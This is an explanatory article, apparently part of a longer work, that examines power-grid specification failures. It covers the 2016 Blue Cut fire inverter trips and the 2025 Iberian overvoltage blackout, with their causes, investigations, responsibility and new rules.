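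Britain had already started to replace the sensitive settings, first on larger generators and from 2019 on smaller ones. After the event, the committee asked the grid operator to consider small generators explicitly when deciding how much reserve to require. Reserve services cost the operator more than £270 million in 2018/19, and losses on this scale had coincided only once before in 25 years. Covering only the largest single loss can therefore be a reasonable economic choice, but only if planners know how many small generators are likely to disconnect as a result of that loss.

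### The Blue Cut fire, 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines in southern California. After one of them, the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. NERC, the North American standards body, attributed about 700 megawatts of this loss to solar inverters that had wrongly calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and disconnected at once. The actual frequency stayed close to 59.9 hertz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped supplying power because the voltage had dipped.

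A short circuit briefly distorts the voltage wave from which an inverter calculates frequency. At 60 hertz, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If the distortion makes a single cycle seem to last 17.6 milliseconds, an inverter that measures only that cycle calculates 56.8 hertz. An inverter that averages over six cycles calculates 59.4 hertz and stays connected.

The rule "disconnect below 57 hertz" did not specify how long an inverter should measure frequency before disconnecting. NERC later revised its standard to require inverters to calculate frequency over a window of time. If "frequency" in the original rule meant the frequency of the grid, the inverters implemented the rule wrongly. The event was a specification failure only if the word meant whatever the inverter calculated at that instant, because the inverters then followed the rule.

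### Too much voltage in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost their supply, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing on their conclusions, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as the first blackout of its kind, caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

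Some of the extra voltage came from the power lines. A line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars and absorbs 100 when fully loaded, a net absorption of 40. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it adds 35 megavars to the grid and raises the voltage.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes how, through this effect, the remedy for one problem caused another. In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage twice began to swing. Operators reconnected ten lines and reduced exports to France, and the swings died down. But both measures reduced the current on many lines, so the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings.

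Power plants could have absorbed the surplus, but most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power was a fixed share of their active power. For a plant with a share of 20%, the rule is:

reactive power absorbed = 0.2 × active power

One plant absorbs 20 megavars when it produces 100 megawatts and 10 megavars when it produces 50, whatever the voltage. Another absorbs 2 megavars for every kilovolt above 400. If output halves from 100 megawatts at both plants while the voltage rises from 410 to 415 kilovolts, the first plant's absorption falls from 20 megavars to 10, while the second's rises from 20 to 30.

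Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). If they all had the share in the example, the reduction removed 100 megavars of absorption while the voltage was already rising. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, states in its report that the plants' behaviour complied with Royal Decree 413/2014.

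Spain had for many years required the capability to control voltage but had not used it, according to a presentation by EPRI (2025), so equipment was not the obstacle. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt help control voltage, and Bialek points out that the country had no voltage problems until the Spanish collapse reached it. Portugal also has a lower voltage limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the voltage-control rule.

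### Right for 75% of the time

Spain relied mainly on conventional power stations to control voltage. Each had a target for reactive power, and the rules required its actual output to match the target at least 75% of the time. A plant could therefore miss its target for 15 minutes in an hour and still comply, but the collapse took less than 90 seconds. The ENTSO-E panel also found that the requirements did not specify dynamic behaviour, meaning how a plant should respond as the voltage changes, and that missing the target had no financial consequence. A dynamic requirement might look like this, with an illustrative limit of five seconds:

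G (voltage too high → F[0,5] absorption on target)

Some plants did not achieve even the 75%. That was a failure to comply, although the panel allows that some may have had exemptions.

### A limit with no room above it

Another gap lay between Spain's voltage rules for its grid operator and those for its generators. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435 at times, under a procedure that dates from 1998, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Keeping the voltage below 420 leaves a margin of at least 15 kilovolts before generators may disconnect, but at 435 the margin is 5 kilovolts for some generators and zero for others. Many plants could therefore have disconnected at once even if the operator and the generators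 had all followed their rules.

That margin does not explain the first disconnections, because the voltage on the main grid was still below 435 kilovolts when they happened. Some owners had broken the rules by setting their protection to act at a lower voltage than allowed, in some cases without any delay. But many wind and solar plants share a local network that connects to the main grid through a transformer. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes how a fast voltage rise on the 400-kilovolt side can cause excessive voltage on the local side. A limit on the main grid's voltage therefore does not directly protect the plants behind the transformer.

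### The cascade

The panel identified three large losses of generation in southern and western Spain.

| Time | Power lost (MW) | Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

The first loss occurred when protection equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada because of high voltage. Each loss raised the voltage further, because the plants stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that carried their output became less loaded. At the 20% share used in the earlier example, the three losses would have removed about 400 megavars of absorption. Rooftop solar systems were also disconnecting, and operators had no measurements of most of them.

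Connecting more shunt reactors would have helped. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, but staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. According to Bialek, about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

As generation disappeared, frequency fell, and automatic equipment began to cut off customers, as it had in Britain in 2019. This is the correct response to a shortage of power, but here it raised the voltage further because it removed demand that absorbed reactive power. Bialek says the blackout would have happened even without this response. The panel concluded, according to Power Magazine, that the emergency plans worked as designed but were not equipped to stop a fast collapse caused by high voltage. More rotating machinery would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to a passage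 from the final report in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

### Who was responsible

Accounts of who was responsible differ, partly depending on who produced them. The Spanish government blamed both the grid operator and several generators. According to pv magazine, its energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said the operator had planned too little voltage control and the generators had absorbed less reactive power than expected.

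Red Eléctrica decides each day how many conventional power stations must run to control the voltage. Its report states that these stations were already obliged to control voltage dynamically. On that view, some generators broke an existing rule. But the expert panel found that the requirements did not specify dynamic behaviour. Without a definite standard for how fast or how well stations must control voltage, it is hard to prove afterwards that any of them broke the rule.

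The EPRI review puts more weight on the operator's decisions. The number of units scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025, and one that became unavailable the night before was not replaced. Operators also made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, which can make the state of the grid harder to track. EPRI says it does not assign blame, but the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and Iberdrola supplied much of the data.

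The expert panel was less exposed to such interests. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), its leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, but its members included one person from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. The panel did not assess legal liability.

That task falls to the CNMC. In April 2026 it opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement and 19 cases against power plants for suspected "serious" ones, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026). It stressed that opening these cases does not in itself attribute the blackout to the companies. More cases followed, and in October Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to close about fifty in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. By early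 December the CNMC had calculated the first proposed fines, all for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

The CNMC also concluded in March 2026 that existing rules and tools made it possible to avoid the blackout. There may still have been a specification failure, because the written rules may not have required anyone to take the steps that might have prevented it, such as running more conventional power stations.

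If every plant had complied, conventional stations would have absorbed their target amount of reactive power more often, and fewer plants would have disconnected early. But renewable plants would still have absorbed less as their output fell, and staff would still have switched the reactors by hand. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It is uncertain whether compliance alone would have provided that margin, so the blackout was probably partly a specification failure, made worse by breaches of existing rules.

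### New rules for voltage

Spain has changed the rule that tied reactive power to output. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules followed in 2026, according to Bialek. An authorised plant can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, even if its output is falling.

According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the expert panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the root causes. They include keeping Spain's 400-kilovolt grid within the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, connecting reactors automatically, and requiring small solar systems to stay connected during brief periods of high voltage. The panel also wants grid operators to check the protection settings of generators and to investigate unexpected disconnections during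 normal operation. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

Bialek warns that changing the rules for individual plants may not be enough, because engineers do not yet fully understand how thousands of inverters behave together. The investigation traced the first of the two swings before the blackout to the controls of a single renewable plant.

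### Four kinds of omission

The four failures differ in what the written rules left out.

| Failure | Rule as written | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian line | The screen shows the restrictions in force | What happens if one fault stops both the upload and the screen |
| British trains | After low frequency, a technician must reset the train | That every train meets the low frequency at once |
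| Blue Cut fire | The inverter disconnects below 57 Hz | How long to measure the frequency |
| Iberian blackout | Renewable plants absorb a fixed share of their output | The voltage that the absorption was meant to control |

Each omission calls for a different check. On the Cambrian line, engineers could have stopped each part of the software in turn and watched the screen. Inverter makers could have tested their products with voltage recorded during a short circuit. In Spain, someone could have compared the highest voltage the operator was allowed to reach with the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect, and then simulated a fall in renewable output on a lightly loaded grid.

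To find the problem in Britain, engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet on one power supply and check whether there were enough technicians for all the stopped trains. Testing a single train more thoroughly would not have revealed it, because one train that stops at 49 hertz and waits for a technician causes only a local delay.
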